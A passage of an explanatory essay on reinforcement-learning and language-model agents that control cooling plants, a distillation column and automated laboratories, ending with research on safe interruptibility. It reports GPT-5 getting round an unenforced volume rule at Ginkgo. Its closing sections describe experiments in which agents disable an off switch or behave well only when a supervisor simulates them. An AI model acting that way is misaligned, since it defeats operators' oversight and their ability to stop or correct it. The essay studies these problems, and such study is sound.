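To test the networks, Luo and colleagues worked with cooling experts to collect a few dozen relationships that a good network should have learned, such as the fact that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. They checked each relationship against the records. In each test, they changed one action, for instance by moving a setpoint half a degree, and compared the network's predicted change in energy use with the expected change. They chose which network to put into service largely by its combined score on these tests, even when another network made smaller prediction errors overall.

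The expected answers are facts about pumps and chillers that data can confirm, so Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about engineers selecting for what looks right to them applies little here. The tests make the networks agree with the experts about the plant without giving the networks any representation of the experts.

### Server rooms and the people watching videos

Data centres have hardly any occupants, and Luo and colleagues report that the load in Google's is fairly stable compared with a commercial building's. But the heat comes from servers, and most servers are busy because people elsewhere are using them.

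*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that controls cooling in two server rooms hosting a large Chinese video-sharing website. Each room has 10 or 11 units that cool the air with chilled water. The agent sets each unit's fan speed and water valve every five minutes. Its roughly 80 inputs include temperatures, humidity and server power. If more people watch videos in the evening, the agent receives this as a rise in server power.

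It learned entirely from offline data: 20 months of records from one room and 15 from the other. Conventional controllers had produced them, one for each unit, which operators tune by hand and set cautiously to prevent overheating. The reward is

$$r=r_0-\beta_1\sum_m f_m^3-\beta_2\sum_n\ln\left(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\right)-\beta_3\sum_m o_m-\beta_4\sum_m\ln\left(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\right).$$

Here $f_m$ is the fan speed of unit $m$ and $o_m$ is its valve opening. The fan speed is cubed because a fan that turns twice as fast needs eight times the power. $T_n$ is the temperature at sensor $n$ in the aisles that supply the servers with cold air, and $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving unit $m$. The logarithms penalise temperatures near or above a threshold. The penalty is 0.13 at two degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold, and 2.13 at two degrees above it. The constant $r_0$ keeps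 the reward positive.

People chose both thresholds. The cold-aisle threshold, $\rho_T$, is 25 °C, the industry standard. Zhan and colleagues added the other, $\rho_L$, as an extra precaution and set it after consulting the engineers on site.

People also influenced the weights, though less obviously. Zhan and colleagues set each $\beta$ to one divided by the average size of its term in the old records. If the old controllers ran the fans fast, the fan term has a high average and gets a low weight, so the new agent loses less reward for running them fast. The operators' caution thus helped determine how heavily the reward counts energy relative to temperature. This may not have mattered much in practice. When Zhan and colleagues multiplied the weight on cold-aisle temperature by five and by ten in a small test room with 22 servers, the energy used for cooling barely changed.

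Training also makes the policy partly imitate the old controllers. It subtracts the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one, $(\pi(s)-a)^2$, from the quantity it maximises, because a policy that learns only from records can overrate actions that nobody has tried. Zhan and colleagues balanced this imitation with a constraint from physics. Their network predicts how the room will change and how the same change would run in reverse, and training penalises any mismatch between the two. This helps the network make sensible predictions for conditions that the records don't cover.

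A policy that imitates a controller tuned by a person picks up only a trace of that person's caution. If operators had moved the fans and valves themselves, the same squared term would train the policy to do what an operator would have done in each situation, making it a behavioural model. The formula is the same in both cases, so engineers who want to keep such models out have to know who or what produced the records.

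The other trace, the viewers' daily rhythm, is of limited use to this agent. The agent looks further ahead than the campus agent, because with a discount factor of 0.99 a reward eight hours away still has 38 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. But a forecast of the evening peak would help only if the agent's afternoon actions still had an effect by then. The agent can adjust fans and valves at the next step and read the servers' power directly, so it can wait for the peak and then respond. Its cooling also could not affect how many videos people watched, as long as the servers kept working.

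During 2024 the agent ran for more than 2,000 hours without breaking a temperature limit. The data centre's operator let it control four air-cooling units in each room at first, then six and finally all of them. The agent cut the units' energy use relative to the servers' by 14 to 21 per cent.

Meta trained its agent in a simulator to avoid relying on old records alone. Its data centres draw in outside air, and the agent sets how much of it the fans supply. The simulator calculates temperatures and energy use from the building's construction, the weather and the servers' power. During training, the agent starts from situations in the historical data, tries various airflows in the simulator and updates its policy with the ones that earned the most reward. Engineers can also simulate conditions that have never occurred, so the method works for a new data centre that has no history of users.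 In one pilot region, it cut the supply fans' energy use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent. The airflow the agent chose rose and fell with the servers' load over the day. The current load was one of its inputs, so it could follow people's habits without predicting them.

### Was Google's system reinforcement learning?

Google's data centres are the most famous case of AI cooling, but it is doubtful whether they belong in this list. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, declines to count them as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public first-hand source shows that the controller was not predictive control. Model predictive control uses a model of the plant to plan a series of actions, carries out the first and then plans again. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that Google used this method in at least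 one project, which reduced cooling costs by 17.9 per cent. However, Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, call their method a reinforcement-learning algorithm and say that it is similar to the one Google described for its data centres in 2018.

The disagreement is partly about words. Luo and colleagues' agent forecasts the result of each possible action 15 minutes ahead and takes the action with the best forecast, which is similar to predictive control with a very short plan. The main difference is that the agent learns to forecast from the results of its own trials. Whether a model of human behaviour would be useful to either kind of controller depends on how far ahead the controller looks, what it can observe and whether people react to it, rather than on what the method is called.

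The savings are hard to compare as well. In August 2026, Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warned that the double-digit figures in circulation are not always directly comparable and may say little about what other operators can achieve. The best-known figure is still Google's from 2016, a reduction of up to 40 per cent in cooling energy. The systems described here illustrate the problem:

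| System | Reported saving | What the percentage refers to | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 9% and 13% | Energy of the whole chiller plant | Rules tuned before the trial |
| Musgrave and colleagues | 28% | Electricity used by the chillers | The university's existing rules |
| Zhan and colleagues | 14–21% | Energy of air-cooling units per unit of server energy | Separate controllers tuned by hand |
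| Meta | 20% | Energy of the supply fans | The previous airflow settings |

A large percentage saving may mean only that the old controller was bad, or that the percentage refers to a small part of the system. In one of Zhan and colleagues' rooms, the air-cooling units drew about 25 kilowatts while the servers drew 550, so cutting the units' energy use by a fifth would save the equivalent of about 1 per cent of the servers' use. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that simplified assumptions about occupancy or load inflate simulated performance. Real users are evidently less regular than simulated ones, so a controller trained on simulated users may do worse with real ones.

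### A distillation column that people used to run by hand

Chemical plants are further from the public than cooling plants, but they depend more on skilled operators. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of plant control systems, ran a reinforcement-learning agent on a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant. A distillation column separates liquids by heating them so that the one with the lower boiling point evaporates first. Yokogawa (2022) explains that the two substances in this column boil at similar temperatures, and that the column uses as much waste heat as possible. A shower of rain or snow can disrupt it. Conventional automatic controllers couldn't handle this, so experienced operators had been deciding the valve positions themselves, day and night.

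The agent controlled the column for 35 days while people did little more than watch, and everything it produced was good enough to sell. By March 2023 it had run for almost a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C, and the plant adopted it permanently. According to Yokogawa (2023), it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, and the same trained agent kept working after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown.

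The job had depended on human judgement, but this agent didn't learn from the operators. It trained in a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design data, and past operating records served only to check it afterwards. The main disturbance was the weather, so there was less human behaviour to learn than in an office building. People's knowledge entered through the reward. Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, said the reward should closely incorporate what the process industry knows about control. As with the other fixed rewards, the agent had nothing to gain from understanding the people who wrote it.

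Before the agent was allowed to move any valves, veteran operators reviewed the instructions it would have given on live data, and their satisfaction was one of the criteria. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits supports this arrangement. The agent had never trained on the operators' choices or opinions, so their approval was reasonably independent evidence that its instructions were good. Another check was whether the column's product met its specification.

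Yokogawa has since used the algorithm on a larger scale. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several agents, also trained first in a simulator, now work together to control the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Early results show that the plant uses 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and that operators have to intervene much less often. In November 2026 the company began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026).

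Yokogawa's 2022 account also describes other uses of AI in plants that involve more modelling of people. In one, AI takes over from operators in entering target values for the automatic controllers, and in another it suggests these values to them. Both use past control data. Yokogawa expects the suggestions to even out differences between skilled and less skilled operators, which would make sense if the system had learned what skilled operators tend to do. Such a system would be modelling operators' behaviour, and it could be used in the same control room as an agent that has learned nothing from operators.

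## Self-driving laboratories

A self-driving laboratory can choose experiments without any data about people, but the best-known ones start from what chemists and biologists have written. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) describe three parts of such a laboratory: automated instruments, AI that designs the experiments, and software that coordinates everything. The amount of information the AI has about people depends mostly on the data it starts with, which can be a few measurements or a large part of the scientific literature.

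### Choosing the next experiment with a formula

Bayesian optimisation needs the least human input. It suits problems in which each experiment is expensive and nobody has an equation for the result. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *La Agente Óptima* that it has become the preferred method for many such tasks in chemistry.

The method fits a statistical model to the results so far. For settings $x$ that nobody has tried, the model predicts an average result $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is small close to settings already tested and larger further away. A formula then scores every candidate. A common one is expected improvement, the average amount by which the new result $y$ would beat the best result so far, $f^*$, if a worse result counts as zero:

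$$\text{EI}(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\,y-f^*)\right]=(\mu-f^*)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu-f^*}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the area under the curve to the left of $z$.

In an invented example, a chemist wants the highest yield from a reaction and lets the program vary the temperature. The yield was 40 per cent at 60 °C and 60 per cent at 80 °C, so $f^*$ is 60. The model makes these predictions for three other temperatures:

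| Temperature | Predicted yield (%) | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 51 | 3 | 0.001 |
| 85 °C | 61 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 100 °C | 57 | 10 | 2.7 |

At 85 °C the yield has a 69 per cent chance of exceeding 60 per cent, but probably not by much. At 100 °C the chance is only 38 per cent, but the improvement could be large, so the program runs the reaction at 100 °C. Suppose the yield is 66 per cent. That becomes the new $f^*$, and the program fits the model again to all three results. If the model now predicts 62.5 per cent at 85 °C, with a standard deviation of 2, the expected improvement there drops to 0.03 and the program searches elsewhere.

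The chemist decides which settings the program may vary, over what range, and what counts as a good result. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a more general rule with more room for such decisions. It scores an experiment $a$ by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(y,a)\right]+\eta I-\lambda\,\text{Cost}(a)-\kappa\,\text{Risk}(a),$$

where $U$ is the usefulness of the result and $I$ is how much the result should reveal about the system under study. Expected improvement is the special case in which $U$ is the improvement and the three weights $\eta$, $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ are zero. A cautious laboratory would choose a large $\kappa$. But the program gains nothing by understanding that caution, because the weight is a fixed number.

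Expected improvement also scores only the next experiment, so it does not reward the program for influencing anyone who might affect later ones. The laboratory's routines could still show up in the data. If a technician mixed fresh solutions every Monday and they slowly spoiled, yields would fall over the week. The model would treat the decline as noise unless somebody gave it the date as an input. It could then learn the weekly pattern created by the technician's routine.

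### Recipes from published chemistry

A program like this starts every problem with no built-in knowledge of chemistry. The designers of the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, wanted their system to start with some of a chemist's background knowledge. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the A-Lab tried to make 58 inorganic compounds as powders.

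The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures. A program picked out compounds that should be stable according to the calculations and that nobody appeared to have made. The researchers excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, and anything that would react with air. This left 146 compounds, from which they chose the 58 whose starting powders were easy to obtain. They fixed this list before the laboratory started work.

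A recipe lists the powders to mix, called precursors, and the temperature to heat them to. Text-mining software had extracted 33,343 recipes from 24,304 publications. The planner's first suggestion for a target used the precursors most common in these recipes. For later suggestions, a network compared the target with known compounds, measuring similarity by how chemists had made them, and the planner copied the precursors of the closest match. If those precursors didn't supply every element in the target, another model predicted the missing one. A separate model, also trained on published data, proposed the temperature.

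Robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace for four hours and ground up the product. An instrument then measured how the product scattered X-rays, producing a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. A neural network trained on simulated patterns identified the crystals in the sample. To estimate confidence, the system ran the network 100 times with half of its connections switched off at random, and took the most frequent answer. Another program confirmed the answer by adjusting a calculated pattern until it matched the measured one.

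If the published recipes all produced less than half the desired yield, an active-learning algorithm chose further experiments based on the results of earlier ones. It assumed that solids react two at a time. It recorded every such reaction it observed and avoided routes through very stable intermediate products, since these leave little energy to drive the final step. For one calcium iron phosphate, it found a route whose final step released 77 units of energy instead of 8, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent. Active learning improved the yield of nine targets, six of which the published recipes had failed to produce at all.

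### Forty-one compounds, then thirty-six

Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 targets in 17 days and that, to the best of their knowledge, 52 of the 58 had not been reported before. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon objected to the analysis. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton examined the products with their groups, and their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

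Most of the trouble came from disorder. In a disordered crystal, atoms of different elements occupy the same kind of position at random, as sodium and potassium can in a mixed crystal of table salt and potassium chloride. The Materials Project describes only ordered crystals, in which each position belongs to one element. An ordered version of a known disordered compound therefore counts as a new material in the database, even if the compound that forms in the furnace is the old disordered one. Leeman and colleagues judged that this had probably happened in two thirds of the claimed successes. X-rays can't always distinguish the two versions, and they also found the automated fitting of the X-ray patterns unreliable. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the fitting was at the level of a complete novice. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had already agreed that a person could do it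 better, but said that the aim was to show what the laboratory could achieve by itself.

In 2026 an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues settled part of the dispute. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They analysed the X-ray patterns of the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and found the remaining four inconclusive. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), no longer has the word in its title.

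That explanation fits poorly with the original statement about the 52 targets without previous reports. But the two sides disagree less about the chemistry than their conclusions suggest, because the corrected article counts a target as made even if the product is a partly disordered version of it. By that standard, the A-Lab could have made 36 of its targets without discovering anything.

People had left disorder out of the database because it makes the calculations much harder. The A-Lab took both its targets and the X-ray patterns it expected to see from those calculations, so its predictions and its checks on the products both ignored disorder. Evidently, an audit can lose its independence by relying on the same artifact as the system under audit, even if that system has no model of its auditors.

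### What the planner learned from chemists

The planner's recipe models are narrow behavioural models. They learned to predict what a chemist did to make a given compound, and chemists choose precursors for price, habit and availability as well as for sound chemical reasons. The models do not predict how anybody will respond to the A-Lab.

The A-Lab relied heavily on this knowledge. By the corrected count, published recipes led to 30 of its 36 successes. They were more likely to work if the target closely resembled a known compound, which suggests that the models had learned much chemistry along with the habits. But only 30 per cent of the 353 recipes that the A-Lab tried, including those from active learning, produced their target.

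The precursors in published recipes reflect both chemistry and chemists' habits, and the two are hard to separate. The A-Lab has since produced data that would make this easier. *The Precursor Genome* collects 1,035 reactions between pairs of solids that the laboratory ran by itself, with the temperatures, masses and instrument settings recorded. A planner trained on these reactions would learn which powders react with each other rather than which ones chemists prefer, though it would still be limited to the 46 precursors in the collection.

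Several people kept the laboratory running. They loaded vials and powders before each series of experiments and cleaned the X-ray sample holders when the supply ran out. For two failed targets, they ground up the products by hand and reheated them at a higher temperature, which worked. When a rack jams or a precursor runs out at night, the experiments stop and a graduate student gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras from bed and tries to fix the problem, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (June 2026). In the early days, the team attached a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

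A model of that student would not have helped the 2023 planner. It chose recipes by their likely yield, and a jam at night doesn't change a recipe's yield. Such a model could help a planner designed to finish as many experiments as possible each week. If some recipes jammed the robots more often than others, that planner could finish more experiments by scheduling those recipes for when somebody was awake.

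People also refine the machines and decide what the A-Lab should investigate. Ceder is interested in more than better materials, and asks, "Can you build an AI that acts like a scientist?" If that means making the decisions a scientist would make, the AI would need a much broader behavioural model than the recipe planner has. An AI that only had to match a scientist's results might not need one.

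### GPT-5 and the price of a protein

In February 2026, the AI company OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published the results of having GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, plan experiments in Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the work in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The task was cell-free protein synthesis, in which biologists break open bacteria and mix the extract, which contains the cells' protein-making machinery, with DNA, salts, sugars and other chemicals. GPT-5 had to find a mixture that would make a green fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. The protein's brightness shows how much of it a mixture has produced.

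GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells, each plate holding four copies of 78 mixtures. A validation program written by Ginkgo's staff rejected any design that used unavailable ingredients or impossible volumes. Robots then made the mixtures and measured the protein, and software returned the results to GPT-5 as a file. The laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures in six months. The cheapest mixture produced the protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best previously published recipe.

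Most of the plates belonged to six steps, and people intervened differently in each:

| Step | Plates | New for GPT-5 in this step | How designs were selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | A list of reagents and the design rules | Scores from a simulated principal investigator |
| 1 | 32 | Results of Step 0 | Scores from a simulated principal investigator |
| 2 | 64 | Some of the reagents it had suggested | Scores from a simulated principal investigator |
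| 3 | 48 | Internet access, analysis software, a rival group's preprint, more detailed data | At random from the valid designs |
| 4 | 62 | Results of Step 3 | At random from the valid designs |
| 5 | 128 | Results of Step 4 | Scores from a rubric written by experts |

In Step 0, GPT-5 had no examples or results, so its designs came entirely from what it had learned in training. It identified the building blocks of RNA as a large part of the cost and suggested cheaper substitutes such as ribose and potassium phosphate. These substitutes turned out to be important in the rival group's recipe, though GPT-5 had not yet received that group's preprint.

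Smith and colleagues supplied the preprint in Step 3, and cost fell and yield rose sharply. They can't say how much the preprint contributed, because GPT-5 received new software and data at the same time and Ginkgo's staff had just improved the DNA and the cell extract. All six of the best mixtures contain ribose and nicotinamide, as the rival recipe does. GPT-5 had suggested ribose independently but had left nicotinamide off its list of priorities, so the preprint may have prompted the use of nicotinamide.

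GPT-5 produced about twice as many designs as the laboratory needed. In Steps 0 to 2, another language model, instructed to act as a principal investigator (the head of a research group), criticised each design and its justification, and the scores helped to decide which designs were tested. Designs with high and low scores both produced good mixtures, and the cost kept falling after Smith and colleagues stopped scoring, so there is no clear evidence that the simulated investigator's judgement helped.

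The rubric in Step 5 graded GPT-5's reasoning for thoroughness and for the variety of the mixtures. These grades are feedback on how a system reasoned, while the measured cost of the protein is feedback on results. Shah and Garrabrant expected feedback on reasoning to be full of human judgement. The scores were used only to select designs, so they could not teach GPT-5 to please the experts, as training on them could.

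### Notebook entries that led to purchases

GPT-5 also influenced the staff through a laboratory notebook, in which it analysed results, proposed hypotheses and commented on problems. In early entries it noted that copies of the same mixture gave very different results. Ginkgo's staff then changed several stock solutions, and the typical variation on a plate fell to 17 per cent. In many other entries GPT-5 suggested reagents that the laboratory did not have. Smith and colleagues asked it to rank these suggestions and bought those that were commercially available. Several ended up in the best mixtures.

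What GPT-5 writes can thus affect what the staff buy, and so the cost of the protein. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, a system rewarded for low cost would have an instrumental control incentive on the staff's purchases. Smith and colleagues gave GPT-5 its results as data and did not describe training it on them, so a persuasive notebook entry could not earn it any reward. But they point out that the laboratory produces enough data for reinforcement learning. If somebody trained a model on many such campaigns, it could get more reward by learning which arguments persuade biologists to buy a reagent. Usually the best argument would presumably be that the reagent works, but training would also reward other arguments if staff tended to refuse reagents that would have helped.

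The mixtures normally stood for 20 hours, but for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. From Step 3 onwards, GPT-5 received the actual times, so its data also contained some information about how much work other customers were sending to Ginkgo.

One of GPT-5's plates broke a rule that the validation program did not enforce. Every well had to contain 2 microlitres of a standard buffer and hold 20 microlitres in total. GPT-5 overrode the buffer volume to make room for more of the other reagents, and the mixtures exceeded 20 microlitres. Staff then added a check to the program. Yunxin Joy Jiao of OpenAI gives a slightly different account in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, saying that GPT-5 had set the amount of water to a negative number and that Ginkgo's technicians saw the problem and ran the plate anyway. In both accounts,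 GPT-5 got around a rule without needing to know anything about the people who wrote it, much as a tokamak agent found an unwelcome use for the auxiliary coils. Smith and colleagues found only one other serious fault in 480 plates, a unit conversion error.

GPT-5 was not responsible for all of the saving. On the reported figures, a litre of the cheapest mixture costs about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for the rival recipe, and makes 27 per cent more protein. More than four fifths of the saving per litre comes from using less cell extract and DNA, and Ginkgo's standard protocol fixed both amounts. The higher yield is better evidence of GPT-5's contribution, although the staff's improvements to the extract and the DNA may also have raised it. The laboratory also needed a lot of human work. Eight people loaded and unloaded the machines or did experiments by hand, six monitored the laboratory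 remotely, and others prepared the DNA, the extract and the reagents.

### Why a language model already models people

GPT-5 had a psychological model before anybody gave it a problem in biology, because its developers had trained it, like other chatbots, on human writing and on people's opinions of its answers. Training on human writing involves predicting the next word, which often depends on what somebody believes or wants. Suppose that in a story Anna hides a letter in her desk, her brother moves it to the attic while she is out, and she comes home and goes to fetch it from the… The likely next word is "desk", because Anna still thinks the letter is there. A model that tracked only the letter would predict "attic". To a lesser degree, the same is true of scientific papers, where the next sentence may depend on which explanation the researchers believe or which objection they expect from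 a reviewer.

All of this remains when the model designs protein mixtures, because it uses the same weights for every task. One instruction was enough to bring it out in the simulated principal investigator, where a language model assessed experiments in the role of a senior scientist.

The A-Lab's recipe models also learned from publications, but text-mining software had first reduced these to precursors, temperatures and other procedural details. The models were therefore trained on what chemists did, with very little about why. This is the main reason the two systems have different grades, even though people wrote the source material for both.

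| Design | What it learned from | Grade of human model |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | Its own measurements | None, or at most a human trace |
| A-Lab planner of 2023 | Published recipes, calculations and its own reactions | Behavioural: what chemists do to make a given compound |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Text of all kinds, people's opinions and its own results | Psychological |

Laboratory tasks also differ in how much they draw on the psychological model. At Ginkgo, the goal was a cost per gram and the designs were structured files, so there was little to interpret. Other laboratories use language models mainly for interpretation. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) introduces AutoLabs, which turns a scientist's description of an experiment into instructions for a robot that handles battery materials.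 Previously, a scientist and an engineer could spend weeks agreeing on the steps. Because the request is in words, knowing what the scientist intends helps AutoLabs choose the right instructions.

A language model can also rely on its knowledge of human writing instead of the evidence from its own experiments. Möller and colleagues cite a test in which Gupta and colleagues randomly shuffled the measured results before an AI agent saw them. The agent performed about as well as before, so its choices must have come from its training rather than the experiments. Smith and colleagues report no such test. The cost at Ginkgo fell with every step, which suggests that GPT-5 learned from the results, but better reagents, software and cell extract could also explain part of the trend.

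In another study that Möller and colleagues describe, a language model and a team of experts each had 160 experiments to find a good catalyst. The language model kept to a narrow group of formulations and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The experts tried a wider range and found a catalyst that was more active on average. Language models tend to do better on chemistry that the literature covers well. For chemistry that it covers poorly, Möller and colleagues consider Bayesian optimisation the better choice, so a laboratory that leaves out the psychological model may lose nothing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) finds that laboratories run by language models can complete the cycle of experiments in limited settings, but that none is yet a general scientist that can work unattended.

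### Keeping the language model outside the loop

Some laboratories built in 2026 use a language model to set up the work and a simpler program to carry it out. In Óptima, a system by Möller and colleagues, a user describes a goal in ordinary language. One language-model agent interprets it, and another writes a program that runs Bayesian optimisation. The program then chooses experiments by itself and calls the agent back only if something needs judgement.

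In one trial, Óptima had to find a liquid that would meet a surface at an angle of 65 degrees. During the run, it detected and corrected a measurement fault. It reduced the angle from 71.4 to 67.8 degrees and concluded that the available ingredients probably could not reach the target. In a five-day trial on another platform, it raised the yield of a chemical reaction from 30 to 59 per cent in 23 experiments. On that platform, a technician had to certify the arrangement of the vials before any chemistry could begin.

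The language model turns what somebody wants into a formula, as engineers did for the cooling plants, so the optimisation program doesn't need its own model of people. The two roles aren't completely separate, because the agent can also revise the formula during a run or propose experiments itself.

*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts with photographs of a laboratory and a scientific goal, builds a simulation of the room and works out how to operate the equipment, partly by trial and error on the real machines. Once it finds a reliable way to do something, it writes a fixed script with sensor checks and instructions for recovering from common problems. The script runs without the agent, which takes over again only when something unexpected happens. In a test, the system made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow, by sending 236 commands to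 a liquid-handling robot and moving a plate of samples between instruments in 19 stages. A person supplied the initial information, approved the plan and could stop the work at any time.

A script that puts a plate into an instrument doesn't need information about the person who approved it, but the agent that writes the scripts keeps memories of earlier runs to use in later tasks. If those memories included the plans that people rejected and the moments when they stopped the robots, the agent would have the data to predict what its operators will accept.

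## Operators who override and correct the agent

Operators can usually take back control of a plant, even one that runs by itself. An agent that loses reward when this happens may have a reason to predict these interventions. Whether it learns to do so depends partly on the learning rule its developers choose.

### Who can switch the agent off

In 2016, the AI for Google's data centres only recommended settings, and operators decided whether to apply them. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators found this too much work and asked whether the system could save as much energy without them. Its successor controls the cooling directly. Like the campus chiller agent, it uses neural networks to compare possible actions every five minutes. It discards actions it has little confidence in and any that break safety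 constraints the operators defined. It then sends the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own constraints before carrying it out.

Operators of Google's AI-controlled cooling system can leave AI control at any time, and their commands override the AI's. The plant then runs on the site's ordinary rules and heuristics. If the AI breaks a safety constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, smoothly enough to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. Google also gave the AI a narrower operating range than it could have, giving up some savings for reliability.

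At the sites that Luo and colleagues studied, the old rules ran the plant by default. The agent could send recommendations, but they had no effect until an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. The AI team and Trane could each switch the agent off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable. Someone at Trane then had to flip the switch again before the agent could resume.

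### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners still think the boxes outside matter more.

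Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour rather than as an event in its environment. The agent then follows the policy

$$\theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s)+\bigl(1-\theta I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi$ is its learned policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the one imposed on it, such as "stop moving". $I(s)$ is 1 if the situation calls for an interruption and 0 if not, and $\theta$ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, in spite of all the interruptions, it comes to choose the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

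Some common algorithms already have this property. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action that actually came next, $a_{\text{next}}$:

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

Suppose a cooling agent can choose between two settings. One leads to a state worth 10 if the agent stays in charge, but half the time an operator takes over there, and her action is worth 4. The other leads to a state worth 8, where nobody intervenes. Sarsa values the first state at 7, the average of 10 and 4, so the agent learns to avoid it. Q-learning values that state at 10 because it counts only the best available action, so the agent keeps choosing it. Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it can learn the value of one policy while the agent follows another. Orseau and Armstrong show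 that Sarsa also becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the operator's.

Q-learning needs to try every action in every state repeatedly, so the proof requires $\theta$ to start below 1 and only approach it over time. The stop button therefore sometimes fails early in training, which few plant operators would accept. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safe in this sense.

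### Which algorithms adapt to an override

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalises the problem to anything that changes an action between the agent and the world, including a supervisor, a safety rule or a damaged motor. It adds to the usual description of a task the probability $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$ that action $a$ is carried out in state $s$ if the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without interference, this probability equals $\pi(a\mid s)$. It can depend on the whole policy because a supervisor may look at what the agent would do in other states before deciding whether to step in.

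Q-learning provably ignores operators' changes to the agent's actions, provided it still experiences every action in every state. It learns the policy that would be best without those changes. Virtual Sarsa, which updates with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, does the same. Empirical Sarsa, which updates with the action carried out, allows for changes in later steps but not in the current one. Evolution strategies, which vary the whole policy and keep the variations that earn more reward, adapt fully. An algorithm's response depends on the quantity it optimizes rather than on whether it learns on-policy or off-policy, since Virtual Sarsa learns on-policy and still ignores overrides.

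In Langlois and Everitt's main experiment, an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. The reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit in either place for one extra point. Before a real run, a supervisor simulates the agent, and if it exploits the flaw in the simulation, she aborts the real run and the agent receives a penalty of 3 points. Doing the real task properly would earn it 2 points. They also used two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random.

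| Algorithm | Behaviour in the supervised task | Reward there | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Tries to exploit the flaw in reality and is stopped | −3 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The same | −3 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Stays in simulation and exploits the flaw there | 1 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves well in simulation, exploits the flaw in reality | 3 | Yes | No |

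For each algorithm, all 100 training runs on the supervised task ended the same way. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two lowest-scoring agents are the best ones, because they make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor. But an agent that ignores interference also ignores the effect of the whisky in the whisky-and-gold task, which makes its actions random. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes the general point that disregarding what one knows about the override mechanism usually lowers reward.

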